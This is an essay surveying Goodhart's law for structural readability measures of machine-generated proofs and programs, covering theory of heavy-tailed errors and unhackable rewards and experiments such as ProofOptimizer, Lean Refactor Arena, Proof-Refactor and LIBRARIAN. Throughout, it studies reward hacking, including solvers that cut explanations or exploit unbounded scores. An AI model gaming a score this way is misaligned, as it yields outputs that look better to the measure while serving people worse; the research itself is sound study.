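Suppose a solver writes 1,000 proofs that the checker accepts, and the designer keeps the one with the highest structural score. Let the score be M = R + E, where R is readability and E is the error. Assume that R and E are independent and that each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

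The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and its correlation with readability is 0.71. The largest of 1,000 standard normal values averages about 3.24, so the winner's expected score is 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Readability and error contribute equally to the variation in the score, so on average half of the winner's score, about 2.3, is readability. A designer who could select for readability directly would get 3.24 on average.

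In general, the real share of the gain is the square of the correlation, as *Photons = Tokens* (2026) explains. That paper approximates the largest of *N* standard normal values as √(2 ln *N*), which works well for very large *N* but gives 3.7 instead of 3.24 for 1,000 candidates.

With a million candidates, the winner's expected score rises to 6.9 and its expected readability to 3.4. Half the gain is still error, but readability keeps improving. The correlation between score and readability weakens, though, to only about 0.24 among candidates that score above 4.6, so the score is little help in identifying the most readable of them.

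Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this combination of a vanishing correlation and a rising goal "benign". They show that it can also occur when readability and error depend on each other. If the two are jointly normal with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*, average readability among outputs that score above a high cutoff *m* is approximately

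*m*(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*).

Under the assumption that readability varies more than the error, *a* + *c*, the covariance between readability and the score, must be positive. If readability and the error are also jointly normal, this initial positive correlation is enough for readability to keep rising as the score is optimized. Designers could then safely optimize any measure that correlates positively with readability, losing only efficiency.

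### Errors with heavy tails

This conclusion depends on the normal distribution, in which extreme errors are very rare. An error has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows. For example, suppose the error exceeds any *x* above 1 with probability 1/*x*³, and readability is distributed as before. The variance of this error is only 0.75, so the correlation between score and readability rises to 0.76. A designer who compared the two measures before training would choose the one with the heavy-tailed error.

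| Candidates | Winner's readability, normal error | Winner's readability, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.04 |

Among 1,000 candidates, the largest heavy-tailed error is typically around 11, while the best readability is only about 3. The winner is therefore usually the candidate with the largest error, and it is about as readable as one picked at random. With ten candidates the two measures perform equally well, so a small trial wouldn't reveal the difference.

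*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version for cases where the goal and the error are independent and the goal has a finite mean. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal, the average value of the goal among the selected outputs returns to its average among all outputs as the cutoff rises. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and the goal has no upper limit, the goal's average among the selected outputs grows without limit.

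Penalizing a solver for moving away from its original behaviour does not always prevent this. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Kwa and colleagues show that it can fail when the measure's error is heavy-tailed. A solver could write its usual proofs almost every time and, very rarely, one with an enormous score. Its average score could then be as high as you like with almost no penalty, even though its proofs were on average no more readable than before.

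Selecting for high scores can also produce worse outputs than not selecting at all. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) found that if the goal and the error both follow power laws and the error's tail is thicker, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. In a model by Majka and El-Mhamdi, the largest errors occur where the goal is lowest, and the goal falls towards its minimum as the score rises. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so a designer can't judge the danger from the tail alone. Dense notation could make error depend on the goal in this way, because a substitution that shortens a line can also make it harder to follow.

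Light tails don't guarantee that optimizing a measure will preserve true quality either. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models (learned scoring systems for AI outputs) and found their scores consistent with light tails, but earlier experiments had found that optimizing such models eventually lowers the true quality of the outputs. Kwa and colleagues suspect that quality and error are not independent. They also give a counterexample in which the measure scores excellent outputs exactly and middling ones with a lot of noise, so strong selection for high scores picks middling outputs whose scores were raised by noise.

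### Which readability measures could have heavy-tailed errors

For a fixed theorem, the number of tokens saved has a maximum. If the solver's usual proof has 5,000 tokens, no rewrite can save more than 4,999. Branches per part and links between parts each have a minimum. Scores bounded in this way can't have heavy-tailed errors in the strict sense, and Kwa and colleagues note that bounding a score prevents the catastrophic case they describe. But they add that a bounded score is effectively heavy-tailed if it can take large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over that range.

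Ratios are more worrying. If the score is the length of the expanded proof divided by the length of the text, a few Mathlib entries would score above 10⁴⁸. Reuse counts also have no natural ceiling when the library can grow, and a solver can raise them by merging lemmas. A description-length score has no natural ceiling either if it rewards the compression ratio instead of the number of bits saved. These scores are heavy-tailed, which suggests but doesn't prove that their errors are too, since readability could in principle vary just as widely.

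Bounding the score removes this danger but leaves the extremal one. Garrabrant illustrates it with a score and a goal that are correlated normal variables, restricted to a disc around the origin. At first, picking the highest score from more samples also improves the goal. With enough samples, though, the chosen sample lies near the point of the disc where the score is highest, and the goal there is zero, its average. By then the result depends only on which points are possible and no longer on the correlation.

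This fits proofs better than the unbounded models do. For any provable theorem and fixed library, there is at least one shortest proof that the checker accepts. How readable such a proof is depends on which proofs exist, and isn't determined by any correlation among ordinary proofs.

### Attributes left out of the score

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider an AI system whose objective counts only some of the attributes of the world that people care about. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. People want more of every attribute, but all of them draw on limited resources. If optimization settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it further and use the freed resources to raise a counted attribute.

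They also show that, under a further condition, optimization eventually pushes people's overall utility below any given level if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that this condition excludes any utility with a lower limit. Readability presumably has such a limit, because an output that nobody can follow can't get less readable. Neth proposes a different condition, that some omitted attribute starts above its minimum and that every state with this attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Complete optimization then leaves people worse off than they were at the start, but not arbitrarily worse off.

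One of his numerical examples applies to proofs if *x* is brevity and *y* is explanation of why each step is there. Utility is *x* + *y*, and the possible outputs satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 with neither quantity below zero. A solver that maximizes only *x* ends at *y* = 0 and *x* ≈ 4.25, so utility is also about 4.25. That is a drop from 6 if the solver started at (3, 3), but a slight rise from 4 if it started at (2, 2). Whether maximizing brevity makes a proof worse therefore depends on how good the proof was to begin with.

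If a proof is scored by length, every token of explanation worsens the score, so the theorem implies an incentive to cut explanation. If it is scored by branch count, the solver has an incentive to move difficulty into features the score omits, such as shared variables. But the theorem's assumptions hold only partly. Attributes of a proof don't always compete, since a better idea can make it both shorter and clearer. When a two-part code assigns the same length to a clear name and an opaque one, the solver gains nothing by giving up the clear name, so the theorem doesn't predict that it will. Proofs also change in discrete steps, whereas the model allows arbitrarily small trades. The theorem describes only the end result of optimization and doesn't give the rate at which the omitted attributes decline.

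### When a measure cannot be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask for a much stronger guarantee, that no change in a system's behaviour raises the measure's expected value while lowering the goal's. They call a measure hackable if it fails this test. When all policies are allowed, including those that choose actions at random, a measure that isn't constant is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the goal does.

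This is so demanding because scores are averaged. Suppose three proofs have readability 10, 8 and 0 and scores 10, 4 and 0. The score ranks them correctly. But a solver that writes the first or the third with equal probability averages 5 on both measures, while one that always writes the second has a score of only 4 and readability of 8. Training on the average score would favour the first solver.

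If the set of policies is finite, unhackable measures that differ from the goal always exist. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three equally important rooms. A score that counts two of the rooms is unhackable. A score that counts only one is hackable, because cleaning that room alone scores higher than cleaning the other two, which together matter more. For a score to be unhackable, the rooms it omits must not matter more together than any single room it counts.

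A fixed theorem has only finitely many proofs within a length limit, so a solver that always writes the same proof falls under the finite case. That doesn't make any familiar measure unhackable, since a single wrongly ranked pair rules a measure out. Sernau's two editions of the Riemann proof are such a pair for length if the readers' edition is easier to read, as its makers intended. A proof that states its main step as a lemma and the same proof with the lemma written out inside it would be such a pair for a two-part code. The chain of 20 small functions and the single function it came from are such a pair for the largest branch count.

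*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition closer to what a designer needs. A measure that correlates with the goal across a base policy's behaviour is hacked if optimizing it leads to worse results than the base policy had. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. Under it, a readability measure can rank a few proofs wrongly and still be acceptable, as long as the trained solver's proofs are at least as readable as those it wrote before training. Designers would have to test this with readers, because the initial correlation doesn't guarantee it.

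### Stopping early

If readability rises before it falls, a designer could stop optimizing at the peak. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied when true reward follows this pattern in small simulated worlds, such as grids in which an agent looks for a goal square. They drew a true reward at random, made a series of increasingly different substitutes, and trained on each with increasing optimization pressure. In 19.3 percent of experiments, the true reward ended below its earlier peak.

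Their explanation is geometric. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward increases fastest in a particular direction. Someone who wants to go north but is told to go 30 degrees north of east will make progress north at first. If they then meet a wall running southeast, following it takes them further in the instructed direction but also takes them south. For proofs, the checker is part of the wall. Once the solver has removed obvious repetition, the only shorter proofs that the checker accepts may be harder to read.

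Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that provably avoids the drop. Applying such a rule requires knowing the angle θ between the measure and the goal, because a step at angle α to the measure can't reduce the goal as long as α + θ is at most 90 degrees. At the wall, θ is 60 degrees and α is 75, which add up to 135, so the walker should stop there.

To apply this to readability, the designer needs an upper bound on θ, which requires data from readers. The model also assumes finitely many states and rewards that add up over steps. Unlike token counts, readability doesn't add up over steps, because whether line 400 makes sense can depend on a definition in line 20. The designer could treat the whole text so far as the state, but that would create so many states that readers could judge only a tiny fraction of them.

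Neth discusses a less demanding policy of stopping whenever things start getting worse. This requires knowing only the direction of change, so regular tests on a few readers might be enough. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports restraint more generally. For any amount of information about the true goal, however small, there is some measure carrying that much information that an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can optimize and improve on the starting point. But this doesn't show that length or modularity is such a measure. Every version of early stopping also needs the human readers whom structural measures were supposed to replace.

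### Possibility and likelihood

The theorems on unhackability show only that failure is possible. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and cite a study by Pan and colleagues in which deliberately flawed rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings. In the simulations by Karwowski and colleagues, about four in five experiments showed no drop. Both rates depend on how the researchers chose their rewards, and neither is an estimate for readability measures.

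The objection is weaker against the results on heavy tails and omitted attributes, which describe where optimization leads if their assumptions hold. A critic of those results has to dispute the assumptions, and much in them is open to dispute.

Even when a measure is hackable, the likelihood of failure depends on how easily the solver finds bad outputs. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing score would rank such behaviour wrongly. Bad outputs under a length score are much easier to reach. Deleting a comment that the score counts, or folding a lemma used only once into the proof that uses it, improves the score immediately. A solver that improves its output step by step would find such changes early.

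How much each change harms readability, and when the harm outweighs the benefit of removing clutter, are empirical questions. The answers depend on how readable accepted proofs are when they are shorter than the solver's usual proof but longer than the shortest one.

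## Experiments that optimized proofs and programs for structural measures

Several research groups have built systems that rewrite proofs or programs to improve a structural score. Their aims included faster checking, better training data and less duplicated code, and most also hoped the rewritten versions would be easier to read. The experiments differ in which score the system optimized, how extensively it searched, and whether people evaluated the results.

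### Training a model to shorten proofs

A language model rewarded for any proof that Lean accepts gets no extra reward for a short one. Seed-Prover, for example, proved the first problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad in 4,357 lines of Lean, with 16 times as many characters as the informal proof. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2026) trained a model to shorten such proofs, partly because their length makes them hard for people to understand.

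Their score is the number of tokens, counted by a rule that ignores comments and line breaks and doesn't penalize long names. The model therefore can't improve its score by deleting comments or abbreviating names, two of the easiest ways to make a text shorter but harder to read. The prompt includes a request for a "shorter and more readable" proof, but the reward depends only on length and on whether Lean accepts the proof.

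Gu and colleagues started with a model of 7 billion parameters and 145,000 machine-written proofs. In each round of training, the model wrote four shorter versions of every proof, Lean rejected the incorrect ones, and the researchers trained the model on the shortest version if it was at least 20 percent shorter than the original. They repeated this three times. They also trained a second version by reinforcement learning, in which a correct rewrite *y* of a proof *x* earned the reward

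(|*x*| − |*y*|) / |*x*|,

where |*x*| is the number of tokens in *x*. Cutting a proof from 200 tokens to 50 earns 0.75, while an incorrect or longer rewrite earns nothing. This reward can never reach 1, so it avoids the unbounded scores behind the catastrophic results on heavy tails. It still pushes the model towards the shortest proofs Lean will accept, whatever they look like.

Reinforcement learning made single attempts better but less varied. On miniF2F, a standard set of formalized competition problems, one attempt by the reinforcement-learned model shortened a proof by 63.6 percent on average, against 49.0 percent for the other model. But with 32 attempts per proof, the other model's best result was slightly better, at 72.3 percent against 70.9. Gu and colleagues therefore used the more varied model for their strongest search. In each round, it wrote 64 candidates, and the shortest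 correct one became the starting point for the next round. After six rounds, they raised the number to 1,024 for two more rounds, for a total of 2,432 candidates per proof.

The average length of 194 miniF2F proofs fell from 334 tokens to 75. On PutnamBench, a set of problems from a university mathematics competition, the average length of 75 proofs fell from 1,468 tokens to 811. The average reduction per proof was 87.9 percent on miniF2F and 57.2 percent on PutnamBench. These percentages are larger than the reductions in average length because short proofs shrank by a larger proportion than long ones.

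The proofs were still getting shorter when the search stopped. On miniF2F the average length fell from 104 tokens after the sixth round to 88 after the seventh and 75 after the eighth, and on PutnamBench it fell from 969 to 890 to 811. The final proofs are much shorter than the solver's usual ones but probably not close to the shortest possible, so the experiment gives little evidence about proofs near the minimum length.

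A smaller experiment used a model as the reader. A model trained on shortened proofs, averaging 85 tokens, scored about 2 percent better on miniF2F than one trained on the originals, which averaged 147. In *LILO*, by contrast, compressed programs with anonymous function names made a model worse at its task. The rewritten proofs that Gu and colleagues print use Lean's existing commands and lemmas instead of invented names, which may be why shortening them did no harm.

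### What a shortened proof can lose

The printed examples show what the score removed. One concerns a sequence in which every term is one more than the term before. The first 98 terms add up to 137, and the task is to prove that the 49 terms in even positions add up to 93. The original machine-written proof is long and clumsy, but it contains an argument:

1. It proves by induction that the *n*th term is *u*₀ + *n*, where *u*₀ is the starting value.
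2. It uses this formula to turn the sum of 98 terms into 98*u*₀ + 4,851 = 137, which gives 49*u*₀ = −2,357.
3. It turns the sum of the even terms into 49*u*₀ + 2,450, which is 93.

The shortened proof consists of two commands. The first expands the sums term by term and simplifies everything it can, and the second finishes the proof by linear arithmetic. Lean takes 10.8 seconds to check this version, compared with 0.9 seconds for the original.

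Someone who knows Lean can see why the two commands should work, so each step of the short proof is easy to check. But the proof no longer includes the formula for the *n*th term, which explained why the answer is 93. A reader could have reused that formula for a sum of any length, whereas writing out the terms only works for short sums. This is the move from argument to hidden computation described earlier. The solver made it because it was rewarded for brevity, and it had no incentive to confuse anyone.

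An even better argument, which neither version uses, starts from the fact that each even term is one more than the odd term before it. The even terms therefore exceed the odd terms by 49 in total, so twice the sum of the even terms is 137 + 49 = 186. A student would probably remember this proof, but stating it in Lean would almost certainly take more tokens than two commands, so it would get a worse score.

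Shortening helped in other examples. One theorem states that the *n*th term of a recurrence with starting values 2, 3 and 6 is *n*! + 2ⁿ. The original 320-token proof wraps the induction in several layers of intermediate claims that restate the theorem. The 34-token version goes straight to the induction, with three starting cases and one general step. Another proof, which writes 22/7 − π as an integral, shrank from 1,097 tokens to 76. The short version states the polynomial division the calculation depends on and leaves the routine integration to Lean, much as a textbook might.

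In both of these, the model removed clutter and kept the idea. Gu and colleagues picked their examples to illustrate particular effects, so we can't tell from the printed proofs how often shortening loses the idea. But the same reward produces both results, and the token count doesn't distinguish them. If both proofs had started at the same length, the one that lost its formula would score better than the one that kept its induction.

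### Adding the effort of checking

Most shortened proofs were faster to check. Of the 194 miniF2F proofs, 114 became more than 10 percent faster. But some became much slower, usually because a short command for trying every case had replaced a more efficient method. One of these was a proof that two positive whole numbers with greatest common divisor 8 and least common multiple 112 have a sum of at least 72. The original proof ran through the possible values of the first number and eliminated nearly all of them before considering the second. The shorter proof tried every pair, which increased the checking time from 4.9 seconds to 74.6.

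Gu and colleagues then repeated the search, this time keeping the correct candidate that used the fewest heartbeats. Heartbeats are Lean's unit of computation and approximate running time. None of the resulting miniF2F proofs was slower than its original, and 138 were more than 10 percent faster. The proofs were still short, averaging 96 tokens on miniF2F and 904 on PutnamBench.

Measuring the effort of checking a proof therefore catches wasteful brute force, but it doesn't detect a missing explanation when the computation is efficient. One printed theorem is that if *x* is negative and 24*x* leaves remainder 15 when divided by 1,199, then *x* is at most −449. The original proof tested every value from −448 to −1. The shortened proof is the single word "omega", the name of a Lean procedure for integer arithmetic, and checking it takes 0.5 seconds instead of 2.5.

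This proof does well on both scores but explains nothing, though the explanation would be short. Since 24 × 50 = 1,200, which is one more than 1,199, multiplying the condition by 50 shows that *x* must leave remainder 750 when divided by 1,199. The largest negative number that does so is 750 − 1,199 = −449. The original proof also lacked this argument, so the rewrite didn't remove it, but neither score would ever lead the solver to add it.

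### Lean Refactor Arena

Gu and colleagues suggest that optimizing length and heartbeats together could improve both readability and speed. Lean Refactor Arena, a competition at a NeurIPS 2026 workshop, scores proofs on such a combination. It provides 60 proofs to improve and a list of Lean versions on which each must work. *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak, 2026) describes the entry that won the track for open-source language models.

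Let *t* be the number of tokens in the new proof, *h* its heartbeats, and *k* the number of required versions, out of *m*, on which it passes. The score is the average of three parts:

- L = 100(1 − *t*/*t*ref), the percentage saved in length
- H = 100(1 − *h*/*h*ref), the percentage saved in checking effort
- C = 100*k*/*m*, the percentage of versions on which the proof works

The reference values *t*ref and *h*ref stay fixed during the search. A proof that matches them and works everywhere scores 33.3, because it gets full credit for compatibility and none for length or heartbeats. Halving its length raises the score to 50, but a 50% increase in heartbeats cancels that gain.

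The formula would reject the two-command proof about the sequence. Its checking time grew by a factor of about 12. If its heartbeats grew by the same factor, H would be about −1,100, while L cannot exceed 100. But the one-word "omega" proof would score very well.

The winning entry averaged 82.18 over the 60 problems, according to its makers. All its proofs passed on every required version, so C was 100 throughout, and the average of L and H must have been about 73. Length and checking effort were thus roughly three quarters lower than in the references.

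To reach this result, Milikic and colleagues searched much longer on each proof than most studies do. They gave a publicly available language model tools for reading Lean's libraries, testing candidate proofs and seeing their scores, and let it work on each problem for up to 7 hours and 57 minutes. A program without a language model then applied 16 kinds of automatic edit and kept those that improved the score. One edit deletes local intermediate claims wherever the proof still works without them. Readers can use such claims to see what the proof has established so far, so removing them could make it harder to follow. The automatic edits improved 28 proofs but raised the average score by only 0.11 points, which suggests that the model had already made most such cuts.

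The prompt allows helper claims inside a proof but forbids new helper lemmas outside it. Milikic and colleagues don't explain the ban, but the scoring rule suggests a reason. Length counts only the text of the proof itself, and heartbeats measure only the work of processing that theorem. Without the ban, the model could bring L and H close to 100 by putting the whole argument in a separate lemma, which is the first of the six moves described earlier.

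The ban also excludes lemmas that would help a reader. A mathematician might want to state a general fact from a proof separately so that others can use it, but an entry that follows the prompt can't do this. Some of the prompt's advice does favour good mathematics, such as looking for an existing lemma or a better representation that removes a whole block of reasoning, and proving a repeated step once instead of several times. But the model keeps the results only if they improve the score, and Milikic and colleagues report no test with readers.

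Milikic and colleagues describe two other systems from 2026 with related goals: ImProver 2, which trains models to optimize proofs by repeatedly learning from their own successes, and Lean Refactor, which retrieves strategies from an annotated collection to balance several objectives. Their own entry borrows some of Lean Refactor's strategies.

### Refactoring without a single score

*Proof-Refactor* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) follows the steps a person might take to tidy a working proof, rather than optimizing any single measure, because a length score favours compression over useful lemmas and a count of lemmas can reward pointless ones. The system first selects fragments that seem mathematically meaningful and turns each into a separate statement. It then designs more general lemmas to replace those statements, proves the lemmas, and rewrites the original proof to use them. One language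 model handles the Lean code, while a second, which is given only the mathematics and the relevant context, suggests which fragments to extract and how to generalize them.

A proof about compact sets of rational numbers shows what the design step adds. The theorem is that for any sequence of such sets, some compact set of rationals fits inside none of them. The proof takes one rational number outside each set, chosen so that these numbers converge to zero. Together with zero, they form a compact set that doesn't fit inside any set in the sequence.

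The original machine-written proof takes 86 lines, many of which show from first principles that this last set is compact. A standard refactoring tool moved that passage into a lemma, but the lemma applies only to the rational numbers, the limit zero and the exact distances in this proof. The refactored proof takes 84 lines and is more modular in form, but the lemma is useful for almost nothing else.

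Fu and colleagues' system introduced two general lemmas. The first states that every non-empty open set of rationals contains a point outside any given compact set. The second states that if the *n*th term of a sequence is within 1/(*n* + 1) of a point, the sequence converges to that point. Once convergence is established, a single existing Mathlib result shows that the set is compact. The whole proof takes 52 lines, and a reader can recognize the steps of the argument. Both rewrites divide the proof into parts but differ in what their lemmas state, so a reader would learn little about which is better by counting the parts.

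The evaluation covered 96 proofs from PutnamBench and 12 from the 2025 Putnam competition. A separate language model scored each result from 1 to 5 on 15 criteria, covering structure, the quality of the lemmas' statements, tactics, reuse and human readability. The model was instructed not to reward a proof merely for being short or having many lemmas, and to penalize unused helpers, mere wrappers and large lemmas that hide the complexity of the main proof.

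| Proofs | Measure | Standard tool | Proof-Refactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench (96) | Average rating | 3.75 | 4.19 |
| PutnamBench (96) | Readability rating | 3.67 | 4.18 |
| PutnamBench (96) | Words cut | 4.0% | 6.5% |
| Putnam 2025 (12) | Average rating | 3.96 | 4.27 |
| Putnam 2025 (12) | Readability rating | 3.99 | 4.26 |
| Putnam 2025 (12) | Words cut | 8.3% | 4.5% |

The system gained 0.45 points on the first set and 0.31 on the second. It received the better readability rating on both the 2025 problems, where it cut fewer words than the other system, and PutnamBench, where it cut more. The number of words cut is therefore a poor predictor of the rating, at least when neither system is trying to make proofs as short as possible.

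It is less clear how well the ratings reflect readability for people. Fu and colleagues compared the model's choice of the better version with that of a human review on 28 problems. They agreed on 21 (75 percent), where guessing would give 50 percent. With so few problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57 to 87 percent. The human review also used the same criteria as the model, so it tests whether the model applies those criteria as people would, but not whether people understood one version better than the other.

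The averages may also hide uneven results. In an experiment on the value of the second model's advice, the complete system had an average gain of 0.31 but did better on only 39.1 percent of problems and worse on 52.2 percent. Large gains on a minority of proofs must have outweighed losses on more than half. Without the advice, the system had an average loss of 0.55, which suggests that choosing good lemmas was the difficult part of the task.

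### Comparing three measures on programs

Programmers face the same choice of measure when they combine duplicated code into a library. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (Kovačič, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared three measures. Its system, LIBRARIAN, takes a collection of programs, writes functions that several of them can share, and rewrites the programs to use those functions. It keeps a new version only if that version passes at least as many tests as the old one.

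Kovačič and colleagues didn't want to minimize the number of tokens, because the shortest program is often incomprehensible. They cite Perl golf, a game in which players compete to write the shortest program in the language Perl. Their preferred measure is description length under a language model:

−log *p*(library) − Σ log *p*(program | library),

where *p* is the probability that the language model assigns to the text, and the sum runs over all the rewritten programs. This is a two-part code in which the library supplies the definitions.

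If the language model gives a descriptive function name a probability of 1/8 and "fn_42" a probability of 1/1,024 in the same position, the descriptive name takes 3 bits and "fn_42" takes 10. A model trained on human code tends to assign higher probabilities to names and constructions that programmers commonly use, so this score, unlike a token count, rewards the solver for choosing clear names.

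LIBRARIAN groups similar programs in threes, asks a language model for eight ways to rewrite each group, and keeps the best-scoring version. On ten collections of solutions to programming-contest problems, description length fell by 47 percent and the number of tokens by 34 percent. The share of tests passed rose by about 6 percentage points, to 90.7 percent.

To compare the three measures, Kovačič and colleagues repeated the selection on six collections, using either the number of tokens or cyclomatic complexity (the branch count discussed earlier) as the score. Selecting for description length also reduced the other two measures, but selecting for either of those didn't reduce description length as much. They conclude that description length is the best of the three objectives in this experiment.

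Four judges also compared 19 pairs of rewrites and chose the better version in each pair. Description length matched their choices best, although token count was also a reasonable guide. All four judges had co-written the paper. They didn't know the versions' scores, but they knew the project's aims. Their instructions stressed that the shared functions should be reusable in other programs, and listed readability as one of several other considerations. The result therefore shows which versions these four programmers preferred, mostly as libraries. The judges didn't have to explain, change or debug any of the programs.

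Choosing among eight candidates is also very mild selection. The earlier comparison of normal and heavy-tailed errors showed no difference at ten candidates, so a measure could agree well with the judges here and still fail under a search like that of Gu and colleagues. The pairs included the highest- and lowest-scoring rewrites, which makes disagreements easier to see, but all the rewrites came from a model writing ordinary code, not one trained to lower the description length.

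In LIBRARIAN's libraries, 38 percent of the functions were used only once within their collection, or roughly four of the ten or so functions in each library. Each function was used by about five programs on average, but a few popular functions raised that average. The single-use functions may be partly due to how LIBRARIAN selected its libraries. It could choose only among eight complete rewrites, so it couldn't keep the good functions in one of them and discard the rest.

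Some evidence suggests that the libraries can help with new problems. Kovačič and colleagues added their selection step to an existing system that learns functions from solved problems and uses them on unseen ones. With this step, the system solved 69.9 percent of drawing problems, up from 49.3 percent, and 94.7 percent of problems about dates, up from 90.2 percent. These are simple tasks, and it was again a language model that used the library.

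The attempt to create shared libraries for whole software projects mostly failed. Kovačič and colleagues asked coding agents from 2025 to combine related projects, and the description length increased in every reported case, sometimes to several times the original. Some agents wrote a library, imported it in the right places, and then wrote the same functions again instead of using it. Such a project has a shared library and links to it, as a modular design should, but the reader has no less code to read. These agents are well behind current ones, so their failures are better evidence of how weak the search was then than of what a stronger solver would do with the score.

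### More modular code with a lower readability score

Language models also restructure code in ways that improve some structural measures, even when nobody searches for high-scoring versions. In *From Human to Machine Refactoring*, Midolo, Tramontana and Di Penta (2026) gave GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, 100 Python classes and a list of standard refactorings to apply where suitable. They ran it ten times on each class and kept every result. Its most common change was moving a piece of code into a new method, which it did 950 times over the ten runs.

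The new versions had fewer style warnings and slightly less complex control flow. But their average score on an automatic readability scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.62 to 0.60, and about 71 percent of the classes scored lower. Midolo and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval of −0.038 to −0.010 for the change, which suggests a small but real decline. They describe the difference as not statistically significant, but they tested only whether readability had improved.

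In one example, a class for calculating with complex numbers originally had a separate method for each operation, with named intermediate results such as "real", "imaginary" and "denominator". The model moved the shared code into a helper method and passed it each operation as a short unnamed function. This removed some duplication, but a reader now has to go back and forth between the helper and the unnamed functions to understand a simple multiplication.

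Modular code can also hide a mistake. In a hotel-booking class, the original check-in method refused guests who asked for more rooms than they had booked, removed the booking if the numbers matched, and reduced it if the guest took fewer rooms. The model replaced this method with four small, clearly named ones, but reduced the three cases to two. A guest could now check in to more rooms than they had booked, leaving the system with a negative number. The new code looks cleaner than the original, but the tests revealed the error. Across all runs, about 84 percent of the refactored classes passed all their tests.

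The readability score in this study is itself an automatic measure, produced by a model trained to predict human judgements from features such as line length, indentation and the consistency of names. Midolo and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research found no strong correlation between any existing readability or complexity metric and how well developers understood code. The experiment therefore shows that two kinds of automatic measure can give conflicting results for the same rewrite, but it can't show which result better reflects how readable the code is to people.

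### What these designs can show

The table lists how hard each system searched and what evidence its makers collected about readability.

| Study | What guided the rewriting | Search | Evidence on readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Tokens, or heartbeats in a second run | 2,432 candidates per proof | No reported reader test |
| Milikic and colleagues | Length, heartbeats and compatibility | Up to 8 hours per proof, then automatic edits | No reported reader test |
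| Fu and colleagues | A fixed procedure | One pass per proof | Model ratings; human review of 28 problems |
| Kovačič and colleagues | Description length, tokens or branches | Best of 8 rewrites | Four authors' choices between 19 pairs |
| Midolo and colleagues | A list of refactorings | None | Automatic score |

None of these studies reports both strong optimization for a structural measure and a test of whether people understood the results. The studies with a strong search provide only scores and a few printed proofs. People gave opinions only on the output of a system that had barely optimized anything. The agreement between description length and the four programmers' opinions is therefore not evidence that description length tracks readability in the proofs of Gu and colleagues. One of those proofs lost an argument, but the studies don't show how often that happens.

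Skalse and colleagues warned that a measure can be hackable without any solver ever finding the hack, so the theorems left open whether one would. The printed proofs show that, with a modest amount of training and search, even a 7-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, can find short proofs that replace an argument with computation. Designers who reward brevity can therefore expect some outputs of this kind, even from a mediocre solver.

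Researchers could use the same method to run the missing experiment. Repeated shortening produces a series of correct proofs of one theorem. On miniF2F, the average length fell from 334 tokens to 144 after one round, 104 after six and 75 after eight. Researchers could give each version to a different group of people who know Lean and ask them to state the main idea, prove a related theorem with the same method, or find an error planted in the proof. If readability rises and then falls as the proofs get shorter, the groups' scores would show roughly where it starts to fall. The theorems should be unfamiliar to the readers, since someone who already knows why the even terms add up to 93 loses little when that explanation is cut from the proof.

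## Experiments with human readers

A structural measure might predict which of several existing texts people will understand best. Rewriting a text to improve its score might also help people understand it better. Training a solver on the measure assumes this second claim, which evidence for the first doesn't establish. Education researchers have tested both claims on ordinary prose, and computer scientists have tested how the size of a predictive model affects the people who use it.

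### Readability formulas as predictors

Most readability formulas combine sentence length with some measure of word difficulty. The Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which Microsoft Word can calculate, is

0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59.

The result is supposed to be the US school grade a reader must have reached. A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores 9.9. Cutting every sentence in half lowers the score to 6.0 without changing a word.

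The US Navy wanted a readability formula for much the same reasons that designers want structural measures for proofs. *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension* (Duffy and U'Ren, 1982) reports that in the 1970s the Navy was adding or revising 400,000 pages of technical manuals a year. That was far too many to test on sailors, and expert judges didn't agree on which texts were clear. In 1975, researchers fitted the Flesch–Kincaid formula to the results of 531 Navy personnel on 18 passages from training manuals, according to *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric* (Tanprasert and Kauchak, 2021).

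Anderson and Davison (1986), in *Conceptual and Empirical Bases of Readability Formulas*, argue that the high correlations reported for readability formulas are inflated, because they come from averages over whole groups of readers and from texts of very different difficulty. For example, a 1928 formula drew on 700 books that 37,000 children said they had liked, and its scores correlated 0.85 with the average reading level of the children who liked each book. In another study, features of the texts explained 80 to 85 percent of the variation in comprehension. When other researchers repeated that study using only seventh-graders and texts suitable for them, the share fell to between 20 and 40 percent. Anderson and Davison guess that it would be around 10 percent for individual readers, though they had no data to test this.

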